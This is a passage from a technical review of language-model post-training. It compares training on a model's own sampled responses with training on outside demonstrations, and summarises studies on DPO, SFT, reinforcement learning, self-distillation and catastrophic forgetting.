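A cleaner test keeps the prompts, judge and training method fixed and changes only the source of the responses. Tajwar and colleagues (2024) made an influential earlier argument for on-policy data in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They compared several ways of learning from preferences, using both small illustrative problems and full-scale language models. They grouped methods that sample from the policy with methods that actively lower the probability of bad responses. Both kinds concentrate probability on some good responses, while imitation spreads it across all the responses in the data.

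*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) compared training a model on its own responses with training it on another model's responses, in seven European languages. EuroLLM-9B wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and a reward model scored them. For DPO, the researchers paired the best response with one scoring about two standard deviations below the average. For SFT, they used only the best response. They then repeated the training with responses from aya-3B, another multilingual model. Neither set included human-written responses. The table shows the average change, in points, on a collection of tests across the seven languages when EuroLLM was trained on all of them together.

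| Training method | EuroLLM's own responses | aya-3B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best response | 0.0 | −6.8 |
| DPO on pairs | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Training EuroLLM with DPO on aya-3B's responses raised scores by at most 1.7 points in any language. Training it on its own responses worked slightly better on average. When the researchers trained on one language at a time, EuroLLM's own responses produced the largest gain, 3.6 points in Italian, while most other gains were about one point or less. When they trained on all languages together, aya-3B's responses gave the better result in Danish. The large difference was in SFT, where aya-3B's best responses lowered scores in every language.

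The researchers conclude that the source of the responses matters and their quality does not. But aya-3B has a third of EuroLLM's parameters and scores much lower on the same tests, so its best responses were probably worse. The researchers also sampled it at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM, which would make its 64 responses more alike and the pairs less informative. Both differences weaken the experiment's evidence about the effect of source alone. A fairer comparison would use an outside model whose responses score as highly as EuroLLM's.

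### Distance and forgetting

Fine-tuning on one task often makes a model worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and reinforcement learning cause. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with many different settings, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. In mathematics and chemistry, the SFT models imitated reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, not by people, and the researchers kept only responses with correct final answers.

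Models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their other abilities as they improved at the new task, while SFT models that improved by the same amount lost much more. The difference was greatest in mathematics. On the chemistry task, 7B and 14B models showed the same trade-off.

The distance between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$ predicted forgetting. This distance was the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, measured on prompts from the new task. Unlike the penalty in reinforcement learning, it averages over the original model's responses. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-recognition task, where the researchers could do about 500 training runs per method, it explained 96%, far more than the size of the change in the network's weights.

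Sampling training responses from the policy keeps it close to where it started. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 25% of the time. If training keeps its correct answers in their original proportions and removes the rest, the divergence of the new policy from the old one is $\log(1/0.25)$, or about 1.4, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct. If SFT instead teaches the policy always to write one particular correct solution, to which it originally gave a probability of one in a million, the divergence is $\log(10^6)$, or about 13.8. This divergence averages over the new policy's responses, while the best predictor of forgetting averages over the old policy's, but the two predicted forgetting almost equally well in the small task.

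Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in that it lowers the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of the text's source on the chemistry task. Training only on the policy's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method that used outside text but also lowered the probability of wrong answers behaved like SFT. At least in this test, the amount of forgetting depended on the source of the text.

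The source of the training data matters because it determines how far the data is from what the model would produce. In the image task, the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, they used SFT to imitate a model already trained with reinforcement learning, and the trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting was the same as with reinforcement learning. Outside text is therefore not harmful if it is close to what the model would write.

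### Using the demonstration as a prompt

That finding suggests a way to use a good demonstration without copying its wording. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, have one model act as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the question $x$ and a demonstration $c$, while the student sees only the question. Training is then on-policy distillation, with the model as its own expert:

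$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

In practice, the researchers got better results by reversing the direction of the per-token KL divergence, and they used a slowly updated average of the student as the teacher.

The method works only if the model understands the demonstration in its prompt well enough to act as the teacher. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the correct tool call in 42% of cases without a demonstration and in all cases with one. The demonstration contains the correct call, so the model could have simply copied it, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in each. The teacher stayed much closer to the original model than an SFT model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. The demonstrations came from ToolAlpaca, a set of simulated cases, and not from human experts.

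Shenfeld and colleagues report that the method achieves higher accuracy on new tasks than SFT, with much less forgetting. When they trained one model on three tasks in turn, it kept each skill while learning the next. With SFT, performance on each task dropped once training on the next began. They also used the method to teach facts, using questions about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The model learned these outside facts while writing its own sentences.

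### What the model would never sample

On-policy training can only strengthen behavior that the policy sometimes shows. GRPO compares responses to the same problem, so a group in which every response fails has no effect. With eight responses per group, only about 8% of groups contain both right and wrong answers if the model solves the problem 1% of the time, compared with about 98% if it solves the problem 60% of the time.

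Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) encountered both situations in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*. They compared plain SFT followed by reinforcement learning with methods that, like CHORD, mix the two. All used about 46,000 math problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, so again the demonstrations were not human. The table shows average accuracy in percent for two models with little or no prior post-training. The two columns average different sets of tests.

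| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best mixed method | 53.2 | 21.5 |

The mixed methods worked fairly well with Qwen2.5-Math, which had seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, but poorly with Llama, which had seen little. After SFT, Llama solved about 60% of the training problems when reinforcement learning began. With the two mixed methods that the researchers ran themselves, it started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. Both SFT and the mixed methods used DeepSeek-R1's solutions, but the mixed methods combined them with Llama's own attempts. Nearly all of those attempts failed, so Llama needed a full stage of imitation before its own attempts were good enough to learn from.

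Limozin and colleagues did not train any model by reinforcement learning alone, so their results don't directly measure the value of outside demonstrations. The CHORD experiments included that comparison, and demonstrations helped much more on hard mathematics than on tool use, which the model could already do about half the time. On AIME 2025, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy from 6.7% to 8.5%, while adding demonstrations brought it to between 11.6% and 17.9%. On tool use, reinforcement learning alone reached 77.1%, and demonstrations added at most 1.4 points.

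Software bugs also caused some of SFT's poor reputation. Limozin and colleagues found that DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, discarded all but the first part of each batch's gradient in certain configurations. Another bug gave the wrong weight to responses of different lengths. Fixing both raised the SFT score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of six tests from 48.3% to 54.0%. Several papers had reported gains over the lower score. Limozin and colleagues list CHORD among the methods whose SFT baselines may need checking, but they did not test it. The CROCO researchers checked their own training and report that the bugs did not affect it.

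SFT still had side effects in the corrected runs. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test with four options, Qwen scored 24.6% after SFT on mathematics, about what guessing would give, and 40.6% after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

A developer can sample from the model to find out which kind of data a task needs. If some attempts succeed and a reliable check can identify them, those attempts are the better training data, because they teach the task with the least disruption. If nearly all attempts fail, outside demonstrations are worth the forgetting they cause, provided that on-policy training follows. For tasks between these two cases, the model can try again with a demonstration in the prompt, as in the rewriting and self-distillation experiments. New facts always have to come from outside, since sampling can't reveal, for example, where an earthquake struck after the model's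 training data ended.

The amount of outside text matters too. One pass over the demonstrations left the CHORD models worse at tool use and no better on one of the mathematics tests, while longer training improved both. A developer with only a few demonstrations in an unfamiliar style may make the model worse without reaching the later improvement, and would do better to give the demonstrations a low weight or use them as prompts.
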